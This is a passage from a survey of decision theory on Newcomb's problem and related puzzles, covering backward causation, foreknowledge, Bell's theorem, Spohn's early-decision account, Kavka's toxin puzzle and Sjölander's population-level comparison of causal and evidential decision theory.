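Causal decision theory gives her no such stable answer. Fleeing looks better as she becomes confident that she will stay, because she then expects Death in Damascus, and staying looks better as she becomes confident that she will flee. The acts have equal causal expected utility when her credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.45. If she derives this credence from Death's accuracy and her credence in fleeing, she reaches it when she is about 45% confident that she will flee. Khan, following a model of Joyce's, gives 47.4%. Joyce's theory permits either act at this point, and if Tereza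 has a suitable randomising device, she can use it to flee with that probability.

To see what Huttegger's agent would do, let x be Tereza's credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and y the same credence given that she flees. The values are:

V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9 × (1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

Staying is better if x + y is greater than 0.9, and fleeing is better if it is less. In Newcomb's problem, the choice depended on the *difference* between two conditional credences, which Huttegger's rule shrinks until taking both boxes is better. Here the choice depends on their *sum*, and the rule does not specify what happens to the sum.

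To fill this in, Khan considers a natural option in which x and y move towards each other at the same rate and meet at their average. Their sum then stays constant, so Tereza's starting values determine what she decides. If x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, the sum is 1, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If Death is a little worse at predicting people who flee, so that y = 0.85, the sum is 0.86, and she becomes certain that she will flee. In both cases the correlation between her act and Death's location disappears, but the advice is opposite.

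Other ways of closing the gap give other results. She would stay if only x moved, rising from 0.01 to meet y at 0.99, and flee if only y moved, falling to meet x at 0.01. Evidential deliberation would end where Joyce's does only if x and y met at exactly 0.45 when her credence in fleeing had exactly the right value. Khan considers such an agreement forced.

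## Treating the choice as a cause of the prediction

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem because they agree that the act has no effect on the prediction. If the act did cause the prediction, both theories would recommend taking one box. The causal graph would contain a chain whose first step runs backwards in time:

act → prediction → contents of the opaque box

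Intervening on the act leaves this graph unchanged, because no arrows lead into the act. The box is therefore full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. The causal formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same values as Jeffrey's. Dominance fails here, as it did in the student's case, because the act influences the state. Price notes that versions with backward causation go back to Nozick's original paper.

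The backward arrow means that what the predictor did yesterday depended on what the agent does today. It does not mean that the act changes the past, as if the box were empty first and full later. The agent must not be able to read the prediction before choosing, because it could then do the opposite. The philosopher Michael Dummett concluded that people can coherently believe they affect a past event only if they cannot find out, before deciding, whether it happened. An opaque box meets this condition because the agent cannot see what is inside before choosing.

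Dummett also described a case in which he thought such a belief would be reasonable. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He does this for months and can find no ordinary explanation. In 1954 Dummett called the relation between the word and the missing bill "quasi-causal", and by 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. Under either description, he thought it would be rational for the man to go on saying the word. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) turn the story into a Newcomb problem by charging the man tuppence each time he says it. Whether or not the envelope already contains a bill, he would be tuppence better off keeping quiet, but he gets no bills when he pays.

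### Price's argument from chance

Price's case for the backward arrow starts from Lewis's own *Principal Principle*, which says that someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance, such as 0.5 for heads on a fair coin. Lewis made an exception for people with direct evidence about how the coin will land, for example from a reliable crystal ball. They should follow that evidence instead.

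In Price's first game, God offers a player a free bet on a fair coin, paying $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Satan, who has a crystal ball, then truthfully tells the player that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50, so by Lewis's exception she should bet on tails.

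Price next lets her decline to bet. Satan's information is now about how the coin lands *if* she bets, and Lewis's decision theory does not allow weights conditional on an act. Price concludes that the theory must go back to a weight of 0.5 and recommend heads. It would be odd if the option of refusing a free bet changed the theory's recommendation.

Price's conclusion follows only if the player has no credence about whether she will bet and uses the chances instead. If she does have such a credence, b, her overall credence in heads is 0.5 − 0.49b. Tails is the better bet once this falls below one third, which happens when b is above about 0.34. Someone offered a free bet will usually think she is more likely than that to take it, so tails is usually the better bet by Lewis's own formula.

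A third game avoids this difficulty. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. The payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. By Lewis's formula, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the player's credence in tails.

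According to Price, Lewis's two commitments conflict, because his view of chance requires trusting the crystal ball and his decision theory requires ignoring it. Lewis could have replied that the Principal Principle concerns what to believe, so a two-boxer can believe Satan's figures and still deny that they are a reason to leave $1,000 behind. Instead, he set decisions with foreknowledge aside, because he found them more problematic than Newcomb problems and had no firm views about them. Price objects that causal decision theory then escapes defeat only by "withdrawing from the field".

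To remove the tension, Price borrows an idea from the philosopher Ned Hall, who dropped Lewis's exception. Hall treats chance as an expert on what to believe given the evidence. If a reliable crystal ball shows tails, the chance of tails given that evidence is not 0.5. In the third game, the chance of tails is therefore 0.99 given that the player takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. Since she decides which to do, she can raise the chance of tails by taking one box. If raising the chance of something is a way of causing it, her act affects the coin.

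Price extends this account to causation in general. On his view, B depends causally on A if an expert, working out for an agent how good it would be to bring about A, would assign B a different probability given A. Newcomb's problem then becomes a case "in which causation is strange", and the causal and evidential theories both recommend taking only one box. Price calls this view EviCausalism. It is *subjectivist* in that it explains causation through its role in decisions, much as Lewis explained chance through its role in guiding belief, but it doesn't make causation a matter of personal opinion.

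Price does not insist on using the word "cause" this way. Someone can keep the ordinary notion of causation and accept that causal decision theory has exceptions, as Lewis accepted exceptions to the Principal Principle. Price rejects the standard two-boxer's position, which keeps the ordinary notion and allows no exceptions.

### Separating seers from brain scans

If an act caused everything it was evidence for, abstaining from cigarettes would cause a smoker to lack the lesion. Price agrees that this would be absurd, and rules it out by imagining a device that randomly assigns people to acts. In the earlier smoking example, the group assigned to smoke and the group assigned to abstain would both have the overall cancer rate of 22%, so Price recommends smoking.

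The coin-toss experiment described earlier applies the same test to predictors. Price recommends taking one box if the predictor is a seer who perceives the future act, since the seer would stay accurate, but taking both if it is a brain scanner, which would not. He accepts that realistic predictors would fail the test, so he favours one-boxing only in "supernatural" versions of the problem.

This puts Price close to causal theorists who define causation by interventions. A random device that sets the act is an intervention, so they should agree with him about both the seer and the scanner. The theorists who still disagree hold that a cause must come before its effect, whatever the result of a randomised trial.

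The test is harder for an evidential theorist to accept. Someone who faces the scanner and makes her own choice still has credences of 0.99 and 0.01 that the box is full, depending on what she chooses, and Price has to explain why she should decide as if a random device had chosen for her. He argues that while she is deliberating, she cannot treat her act as correlated with anything she might find out beforehand, since she could then act to break the correlation. But if the scan's result is locked in a safe, she could learn it only in principle, so she has no actual opportunity to act against it, and the correlation is still part of her evidence. Price admits that a detailed account of how deliberation changes an agent's evidence "remains a work in progress".

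Random assignment can also mislead if a hidden common cause influences both the randomising device and the outcome, or if the device itself disturbs the outcome. In Nozick's original story, the predictor penalises anyone who chooses at random.

### Is this just a new name for correlation?

One objection is that Price has only changed the meaning of "cause", and that relabelling a correlation cannot make an irrational act rational. Price and Liu reply that causal theorists face a dilemma about how to decide what counts as a cause when the causal facts are in dispute.

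A causal theorist might use a criterion for causation that does not mention rational action, such as the rule that causes come before their effects. She then has to explain why a rational agent should care about causation in that sense. Dummett's man wants to avoid bills, and it isn't obvious why he should care that the sender posted the letter before he spoke. Alternatively, she might define a cause as something it is rational to bring about for the sake of its effect. But then she has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can tell whether it is a cause, so she cannot use causal facts to show that saying it is irrational.

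Price and Liu apply the same argument to conditionals. Two-boxers say that a one-boxer who has won the million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Evidential theorists have usually granted this, but Price and Liu's one-boxer replies that the opaque box would then have been empty. She means this as an ordinary causal conditional, so a two-boxer who dismisses it as "backtracking" is assuming the causal facts that are in dispute.

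Their one-boxer asks who would be better off in the long run, rather than treating every correlation as causal. In the smoking case, a causal theorist can show that abstainers would get cancer just as often as smokers, so the one-boxer follows the causal advice. She redescribes the causal facts only if both sides agree that people who take her advice will end up richer.

The dilemma works well against two-boxers who rely only on the order of events, but less well against those who define causation by interventions. Someone deciding what to do clearly has reason to care what would happen if she set the act independently of its usual causes, so this criterion is relevant to rational action. But it also favours taking one box when the predictor is a seer, which is the case Price cares about most.

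Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, argue that the new reply about conditionals does not end the standoff between one-boxers and two-boxers. Two-boxers have always denied that they would have been rich if they had taken one box, and this has never persuaded one-boxers. Bourne and Caddick Bourne see no reason why a one-boxer's denial should be more persuasive to two-boxers. They add that a causal theorist could consistently follow the chances in Price's first game and bet on heads despite Satan's warning. This keeps the theory free of exceptions, but few people would want to bet on heads when they expect tails 99% of the time.

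### News from the future

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that cases like Price's pose no new problem for causal decision theory. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. An oracle who perceives tomorrow the way we remember yesterday could provide it.

One of his cases closely resembles backward causation. On Christmas Eve there are two wrapped gifts from Santa, one for you and one for your sister. One gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and the oracle tells you that the gift you will put it on contains the toy. If you put it on your own gift, you can be sure that you have the toy. Some philosophers conclude that you should do so, and one of them infers that doing so would cause Santa to have given you the toy.

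Gallow thinks you have no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker affects what you should believe about the toy but not where it is. He imagines that your sister, who values the toy at $100, would pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. If you had looked inside both gifts, you would see that she was wasting $90 whichever gift held the toy.

Counting cases supports him. Imagine 400 Christmases in which one coin flip determines who gets the toy and another determines whose gift has the sticker, and each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. The sticker is on the toy in 200 of them, so the oracle can announce this only in those 200. In those 200, you get the toy every time the sticker is on your gift and never when it is on your sister's. Across all 400, you get the toy only half the time when the sticker is on your gift. The correlation comes from looking only at the Christmases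 when the oracle makes this announcement.

A coin toss determined the sticker's placement in all these cases, so random assignment does not remove the correlation unless the test also includes the other 200 Christmases. In Price's games, Satan describes everyone who plays, so this explanation does not apply.

Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, explains the general difficulty with causal graphs. The locations of the toy and the sticker together determine whether the sticker is on the toy, so the oracle's news about this common effect makes the two locations correlated. Treating the act as an intervention does not help, because the intervention also becomes correlated with the toy's location. In Hitchcock's version of causal decision theory, you first work out the effects of the intervention and then take account of the oracle's news. Gallow shows that this version recommends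 putting the sticker on your own gift, and he thinks a causal theorist should reject that advice.

Some versions of causal decision theory make wrong recommendations when the agent has foreknowledge. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 for heads and loses $50 for tails, and the oracle says that the coin will land tails. A theory that uses only the chances values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so it recommends betting even though the agent is certain to lose. Gallow instead holds fixed everything the act does not influence, including the result of the toss, so the bet is worth −$50. He attributes the error to the account of what would happen if the agent bet, and says that causal decision theory can use a better one.

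This remedy does not settle cases where the act influences what the oracle has foreseen. In one such case, which Lewis discussed in letters of 1982, you must fight in a battle tomorrow. Armour would cost your life savings and raise your chance of surviving from 10% to 90%. The oracle tells you that you will survive, but not whether you will have bought the armour. Lewis said he had no idea what would be rational.

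In Gallow's version, surviving with your savings is worth 11, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1 and dying without them 0. The oracle's news is about the act you will actually perform. For the other act, Gallow goes back to the chances. If you are not going to buy the armour, for example, buying it would have been worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The values are:

| | You will in fact buy | You will in fact not buy |
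|---|---|---|
| Buy armour | 10 | 9 |
| Do not buy | 2 | 11 |

If b is your credence that you will buy the armour, the causal expected utilities are:

U(buy) = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

U(do not buy) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

Buying is better if b is above 0.2 and worse if it is below. Jeffrey's formula, which assumes that you survive either way, gives 10 for buying and 11 for not buying, so it recommends not buying whatever the value of b.

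Gallow argues that you know you will survive, but not that you would survive whatever you do. If you buy the armour, it may be the reason you survive, so it is not necessarily a waste. Causal decision theory's advice depends on what you expect to do, which Gallow regards as a defect, but ordinary predictors cause the same problem, as in Fusco's example of the woman in Hoboken. He concludes that foreknowledge presents causal decision theory with an old problem in a new form.

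Gallow's argument works best against people who already accept his causal description of these cases. He stipulates that the sticker has no effect on Santa, but Price and Liu deny that anyone may simply stipulate ordinary causation in such unusual circumstances. The count of Christmases gives him independent support in the sticker case, but he has no similar support for Price's third game, where the correlation holds for everyone who plays.

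### Time travel

Bourne and Caddick Bourne examine a related claim about time travel by the philosopher Nikk Effingham. In one of his cases, you travel back to an archaeological dig where people keep what they find. You want a certain statue more than you want one of your thumbs. A newspaper from the next day reports that someone with one thumb found the statue. Everyone at the dig has two thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks even a causal theorist should cut off a thumb.

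Effingham argues for this conclusion by imagining a bet on whether a time traveller will kill his young grandfather. The traveller is healthy, determined and well armed, but the better bet is that he will fail, because he cannot succeed. Something will stop him, even if it is a very unlikely accident. Effingham infers that improbable events can depend on a time traveller's choices without any physical link between them. He thinks a causal theorist should count this as causal dependence, or as a substitute for it.

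Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this does not show that cutting off your thumb would get you the statue. If we hold fixed that the finder has one thumb, you cannot find the statue with two. But if you cut one off, another person might still lose a thumb and find the statue instead. To exclude this, we would also have to hold fixed that everyone else has two thumbs. It would then follow that you find the statue, and reading this in a newspaper would give you no obvious reason to cut off your thumb. You could just as well keep digging and regret that you will lose a thumb by accident.

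They are less convincing about a predictor that receives an accurate record of the act from the future. They think a causal theorist could rationally try to take both boxes, because trying gives her a chance of getting $1,001,000. But if the act causes the record and the record determines the contents of the box, successfully taking both yields $1,000. She could win the million only if an accident stopped her from taking the second box, and nothing in the story makes such an accident likely.

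### Bell's theorem

Some physicists and philosophers, including Price, take backward influence seriously as an explanation of real experiments. In these experiments, two entangled particles travel to laboratories far apart, where Alice and Bob each choose one of two measurements. Each measurement gives +1 or −1.

Suppose that each pair of particles already carries the results it would give. Write a₁ and a₂ for the results of Alice's two measurements and b₁ and b₂ for Bob's, and consider the quantity

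F = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − a₂b₂ = a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂)

One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so F is 2 or −2 for every pair and its average cannot exceed 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on any pair, so they estimate the four averages from different pairs. Quantum mechanics predicts that the total can reach 2√2 (about 2.83), and the totals measured in experiments routinely exceed 2.

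The physicist John Bell proved the first result of this kind in 1964. It means that at least one of the assumptions behind the limit is false. The derivation assumes that Alice and Bob's choices of measurement are independent of the particles' properties, and that nothing done in one laboratory influences the other faster than light. It also assumes that there is no backward causation and that earlier properties of the particles account for the correlation.

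In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, the physicist Eric Cavalcanti points out that causal decision theory makes assumptions that match those in Bell's argument. Lewis's formula gives each dependency hypothesis the same weight for every act, just as Bell's argument gives the particles' properties the same probabilities for every choice of measurement. Causal theorists also assume that, given the true dependency hypothesis, the act makes no difference to anything outside its influence.

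Cavalcanti turns the experiment into a game. Alice can take $1,000 or play for $1,000,000, which she wins only if the total is above 2.8. Nearly everyone who plays wins. Suppose Alice believes that past events have determined both her choices and the particles' properties, so that the two match. The causal formula leaves out this correlation, just as it leaves out the predictor's accuracy. It gives an expected total of at most 2, so she takes the $1,000.

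Her decision therefore depends on how she explains the correlations. Cavalcanti considers four explanations:

| Causal reading | Explanation of the correlations | Highest total the causal formula allows, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | they have no causal explanation | 2 |
| Nonlocal | influence travels faster than light | 2.83 |
| Superdeterminism | past events fix both the choices and the particles' properties | 2 |
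| Backward causation | the choices affect the particles' earlier properties | 2.83 |

All four readings fit the experimental results, and Cavalcanti argues that a reasonable agent should give some credence to those with a limit of 2. If this credence is ε, the causal expectation of the total is at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), which is below the quantum prediction whenever ε is above zero. He concludes that someone could then set the winning threshold so that a causal theorist would bet against quantum mechanics.

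But changing the threshold is not enough. Suppose ε is 0.01. With many pairs of particles, Alice is almost sure to win under the readings that allow 2.83 and almost sure to lose under the others. The causal formula therefore gives her a 99% chance of winning, so playing is worth $990,000 and she should play. She would refuse only if the sure prize were more than that.

The argument does work if the payoff is proportional to the total. With the same ε, a ticket that pays the total in dollars is worth at most about $2.820 under the causal formula, but about $2.828 under quantum mechanics. If Alice used the causal formula, she would refuse to buy the ticket for $2.825. The smaller her credence in the troublesome readings, the less such mistakes can cost her.

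A causal theorist can also dispute the entry for acausal correlations. To get a limit of 2, Cavalcanti has to assume that the two results are independent given the dependency hypothesis. This assumption is a form of the causal Markov condition, and someone who thinks the correlations have no cause has good reason to reject it here. The causal theorist could instead let each dependency hypothesis specify the quantum chances for both results together. Alice's choice would still have no effect on the chances of Bob's results taken alone, and the causal formula would agree with quantum mechanics.

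Superdeterminism is harder to deal with, although few physicists find it plausible. One response is to ignore it, as we ignore the possibility that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti replies that the tea hypothesis has an equally unlikely opposite, that *not* drinking the tea will destroy the universe, and the two cancel out. Superdeterminism has more in its favour, since it allows no influence to travel backward in time or faster than light. Another response is to accept the result and say, as Lewis does, that the prizes go to the irrational. Two causal theorists who agreed about every experimental result could then make different bets because they explained the results differently.

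The usual ways of removing a Newcomb correlation don't help Alice. She cannot learn the particles' hidden properties before choosing, because she could then use them to send signals faster than light. So she cannot screen off the correlation by self-knowledge or deliberately act against it. Choosing her measurements by a coin toss doesn't help either, because under superdeterminism the past also determines how the coin lands. Alice cannot tell superdeterminism and backward causation apart, and she would win equally often under either. Yet according to causal decision theory, she should play if her choices affect the particles' past, and take the $1,000 if the past has fixed both her choices and the particles' properties.

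## Treating an earlier decision as the cause of both act and prediction

A choice can influence a prediction without backward causation if the agent chooses before the predictor acts and carries out the choice afterwards. On this basis, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976 and, like Lewis, had blamed two-boxers' smaller winnings on a predictor that rewards irrationality. By 2012 he found this explanation "self-pitying" and wrong.

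Spohn keeps the causal theorist's rule but disputes the usual causal graph. Most authors use "choice", "decision" and "act" interchangeably, and their graphs have one node for all three. Spohn gives the *decision* its own node, and by it he means the state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention to do something. The *act* is the later event of carrying out that intention.

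### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in four ways. In all of them, the act and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff, which the table leaves out:

| Best option | Graph without the decision | Graph with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | no arrow between act and prediction | prediction ← background factor → decision → act |
| Take one box | act → prediction | prediction ← decision → act |

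The top left graph is the causal theorist's standard one. The graph below it has an arrow from act to prediction that looks like Price's backward arrow, but Spohn thinks it absurd to suppose that the act really influences an earlier prediction.

In Eells's graph (top right), an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing more about the background factor from its act. Spohn's alternative, which he calls "shamefully simple", makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction. The agent decides to take one box, the predictor detects this decision and puts the million in place, and the agent later takes the box.

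Suppose the predictor reads the decision with 99% accuracy and the agent always does what it decided. The causal formula, applied to the decision, gives an expected $990,000 for deciding to take one box and $11,000 for deciding to take both. Every arrow in this graph runs forwards in time, so a causal theorist who accepts the graph has to accept the calculation.

### How removing a common cause leaves an arrow

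Spohn claims that the graph with an arrow from act to prediction only abbreviates the one with an early decision. To show this, he gives rules for deleting a variable from a graph. Arrows between the remaining variables stay. If the deleted variable was a link in a chain, a single arrow replaces the chain, so smoking → tar → cancer becomes smoking → cancer. If it was a common cause of two effects, a new arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one.

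The barometer shows why the new arrow is necessary. Deleting the pressure from barometer ← pressure → storm leaves:

barometer → storm

Nothing else in the smaller graph could explain why storms are more likely after the barometer falls, so the causal Markov condition requires an arrow between them. But forcing the mercury down would not cause a storm. In a smaller graph, an arrow means only that one variable influences the other or that they share a cause the graph leaves out.

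Spohn thinks the arrow from act to prediction is a "shadow arrow" of this kind. Because the prediction comes before the act, deleting the decision from prediction ← decision → act under the ordinary rule would give prediction → act. Causal theorists who treat acts as exogenous would then remove that arrow, which leads back to the standard graph and to taking both boxes. Spohn therefore changes the rule for decisions, so that deleting one adds an arrow from the act to the decision's other effect, even if that effect came first.

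His reason is that the timing of the prediction makes no difference to the causal structure. If the predictor's computer processed last night's scan only after the agent had taken the boxes, the ordinary rule would draw an arrow from the act to the prediction, and that arrow would remain. It would be strange if what the agent should do depended on when the computer runs.

This argument shows that we should treat both cases the same way, but not that we should keep the arrow in both. If we remove the arrow into the act *before* deleting the decision, neither case has an arrow between act and prediction, and taking both boxes is better.

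The right order for the two steps depends on what the agent controls. Starting by removing the arrow from decision to act treats the agent as able to act independently of its decision, as if someone else had moved its hand. Spohn's agent can affect its act only by deciding, and the decision also affects the prediction, so the arrow from act to prediction fairly summarizes what the agent can bring about. The arrow would be misleading if the agent could still depart from its decision when it reached the boxes.

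A further difficulty is that Spohn's agent knows what it has decided, so its act gives it no new evidence about the prediction, as in Eells's argument. Spohn leaves this knowledge out of the smaller model that the agent uses to compare its options. The agent has this knowledge only because it has already decided, so it can't base the decision on it.

### The toxin puzzle

Spohn finds his argument even more convincing in a puzzle where the prize explicitly depends on an intention. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check this. If you have the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

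The money is harder to get than it sounds, because if you plan to change your mind, you do not intend to drink. The billionaire forbids you to give yourself another reason to drink, such as a contract that would ruin you if you refused. You also may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange to forget the details of the offer.

Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. Intentions depend on reasons to act, and although you have an excellent reason to *intend* to drink, tomorrow afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, sees the same difference between reasons to intend and reasons to act in Newcomb's problem.

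Spohn's version has a smaller prize, $10,000, and an illness of a few hours. To put illustrative numbers on it, let the prize be worth 100 and the illness −10, and let the scanner be right 99% of the time. If the decision comes before midnight, it affects both the scan and the drinking:

scan ← decision → drinking

Deciding to drink is then worth 0.99 × 100 − 10 = 89, and deciding not to drink is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. But if you decide only when you are standing in front of the glass, the decision comes too late to affect the scan. Not drinking is then worth 10 more, whether or not you have the money.

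Spohn argues that the offer requires an early decision, so a rational agent decides to drink and does so the next day without further thought. For Spohn, an agent has really decided only if it refuses to reconsider. He points out that people often go to bed with a plan and simply carry it out in the morning, or decide on a holiday months ahead.

A reader of Kavka will object that you can reconsider when you see the glass, and that you know this tonight. Spohn replies that nobody can regard herself as deciding the same thing twice. He gives the example of a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later decides, just as firmly, not to. An observer can say she made two real decisions, but if she had expected the second when she made the promise, the first would not have been a decision.

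This account of what a decision is leaves open whether a rational agent can decide to drink in Kavka's case. The holiday plan is easy to keep because the reasons for it still hold when the time comes, but the reason for deciding to drink disappears at midnight, and you can foresee this.

Whether you should drink anyway depends on how present and future decisions are related. Under *sophisticated choice*, an agent plans only what it expects to be willing to do when the time comes. Under *resolute choice*, it carries out its earlier plan even if it would now prefer something else. Spohn would like to combine the two and says that nobody knows the right general rule. He thinks his argument doesn't need one, because his graphs of the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem contain only one decision each. But the toxin case is puzzling because you seem to get another decision the next day.

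### Harmful desires and other side effects

Spohn also tests his view on the smoking problem. In the usual version, he agrees with other causal theorists that someone who wants to smoke should do so. In his own variant, the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking:

cancer ← desire → smoking

He concludes that a rational person would not have the desire and therefore would not smoke.

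Suppose that the desire raises the risk of cancer from 10% to 50%, and that, as before, smoking is worth 5 and cancer −100. Someone with the desire can expect 5 − 50 = −45 if she smokes and −50 if she abstains. Someone who neither has the desire nor smokes can expect −10. So it is better not to have the desire, but someone who has it, and has already suffered any harm it will do, is better off smoking. Abstaining helps only if it is part of getting rid of the desire before all the harm is done.

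Spohn's advice therefore assumes that what someone wants is not yet settled. He infers that a rational person would not have the desire, but a good reason not to want something does not always remove the want. Kavka warned against the same inference about intentions. The analogy with Newcomb's problem is also imperfect, because a harmful desire might do damage for as long as it lasts, so losing it late could still help, whereas the predictor examines the person only once.

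Spohn says his whole argument depends on decisions having effects other than the acts they lead to. This assumption is reasonable, since people reveal their intentions through expressions and gestures long before they act. He uses it to defend cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

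*Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*, a University of Konstanz summary of a project that Spohn led, connects this argument with "dependency equilibria", in which, roughly, each player's act is best given what it implies about the other player's act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to learning agents.

### Deciding without having considered the problem

In the toxin puzzle, the agent hears about the offer before the scan, whereas in Newcomb's problem it usually learns about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. Schwarz notes that it is uncontroversial that an agent that learns about the boxes earlier should commit itself to taking one if it can. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages on this basis: before the predictor has gathered its information, the agent should commit itself to taking one box, and after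 that it should take both.

Spohn's account requires an early decision even from an agent who had never heard of the problem. He suggests that such an agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having thought about it. He admits that such a commitment sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account, but insists that it is the only weak part.

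The comparison shows that someone's mind can be fixed on a question she has never considered, but not that she has *decided* anything. A predictor could use a settled tendency to take one box, but a tendency the agent never chose looks more like the background factor in Eells's graph. Spohn himself agrees that the agent should take both boxes given that graph.

An agent might start to deliberate only when it is in front of the boxes. If it was already committed to one box, the commitment has had its effect and deliberation can only reveal it. If it was committed to both boxes, the opaque box is probably empty, and a change of mind won't fill it. If it had no commitment, the predictor must have relied on something else, and a decision made now comes too late to affect the prediction. Spohn's argument explains why it would be good to have been committed to one box, but it doesn't help an agent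 that had no such commitment.

Spohn adds that being rational is enough to commit the agent to one box, and that the predictor observes the agent's consistent rationality. But this supports one-boxing only if rational agents take one box. If they take both, a predictor that recognises rationality will leave the opaque box empty. One-boxers and two-boxers can each give a consistent account of how the predictor responds to rational agents, as in Lewis's standoff over wealth.

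In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) defend a related view that doesn't require a separate early decision. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time, so her final choice is part of a longer process that has already influenced the predictor.

They compare this to a golf swing. Golfers who plan to stop their swing early hit bad shots, even though the follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, because the two halves of the swing are not independent. An injured golfer who overlooks this might reason that she can safely skip the follow-through, since it won't improve the shot whether she has hit the ball well or badly.

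However, the golfer can decide on the whole swing before she starts. An agent that first hears about the boxes after the prediction is more like a golfer who begins to think about her swing when the ball is in the air. Coherence by itself also does not favour taking only one box. In Viger and colleagues' story, a philosophy student takes both boxes because she accepts the dominance argument. She wins only $1,000, but her choice is consistent with her other beliefs.

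Arguments from commitment can also support taking one box where evidential decision theory does not. Schwarz found that many of his undergraduates who favoured one box argued from commitment. After some discussion, many accepted that their argument would also support taking one box if both boxes were transparent. Evidential decision theory recommends taking both in that case, because an agent's act gives it no further evidence about money it can already see. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out a theory of that name, which does not need an early decision because it treats the prediction as depending on the agent's decision procedure, regardless of when the agent decides.

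### Choosing a decision theory for a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also puts a common cause behind the act and the prediction, but his common cause is the decision theory that the agent follows:

prediction ← decision theory → act

The predictor might, for example, pick up differences in eye movements or brain activity between people who follow different theories. It can also use background factors that may influence which theory a person follows, such as age and education. The act does not influence the prediction.

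Sjölander compares the theories from the position of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same one, perhaps through education. The best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average payoff. Let P(C) be the probability that the predictor expects a person to take both boxes if the policy-maker imposes causal decision theory, and P(E) the same probability if she imposes evidential decision theory. The effect of the imposed theory on the prediction is:

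Δ = P(C) − P(E)

Causal agents take both boxes, so they always get the $1,000, and they also get the million whenever the predictor expected them to take one. Evidential agents get only the million, and only when the predictor expected them to take one box. The average payoffs are:

Everyone causal: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(C))

Everyone evidential: $1,000,000 × (1 − P(E))

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ. Causal decision theory therefore does better on average if Δ is below $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001, and evidential decision theory if Δ is above 0.001. The threshold for q − r was also 0.001, but q − r measured how the contents of the box depend on the act, whereas Δ measures how the prediction depends on the decision theory.

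This result requires every causal agent to take both boxes and every evidential agent to take one. To ensure this, Sjölander assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to prefer one box. With these prizes, the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing must be more than 0.001 higher for people who take both boxes than for people who take one.

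That difference is not the same as Δ, because a predictor can be very accurate even if people's decision theories have no effect on it. Suppose that half the population follows each theory, and that education matches people's theories so closely that a predictor using only education is right 99% of the time. If the policy-maker now converts everyone to one theory, their past education stays the same, so the predictor still expects half of them to take both boxes. A predictor that detects the theory itself would stay 99% accurate. The average payoffs after the conversion would be:

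| What the predictor uses | Δ | Everyone causal | Everyone evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| The decision theory itself | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |

Before the conversion, evidential agents average $990,000 and causal agents $11,000 with either predictor. An evidential theorist may therefore object that Sjölander's standard already favours causal reasoning, because he judges a theory by what would happen if someone *set* which theory agents follow, not by how well its present followers do. Sjölander can answer that a policy-maker needs to know the effects of her policy. In the education example, converting everyone to evidential decision theory would destroy the correlation that made it look profitable.

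Sjölander also proposes a *personal decision theory*, which tells each agent to maximize its own payoff instead of the average payoff in the population. It gives the best average result of any theory if agents have correct beliefs and the choice of theory affects payoffs only through the act. For example, if smoking is good for some people and bad for others, each person can do what suits her. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when the theory also affects the prediction. Personal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. Sjölander assumes that theories which recommend the same act lead to the same predictions, so the two theories do equally well.

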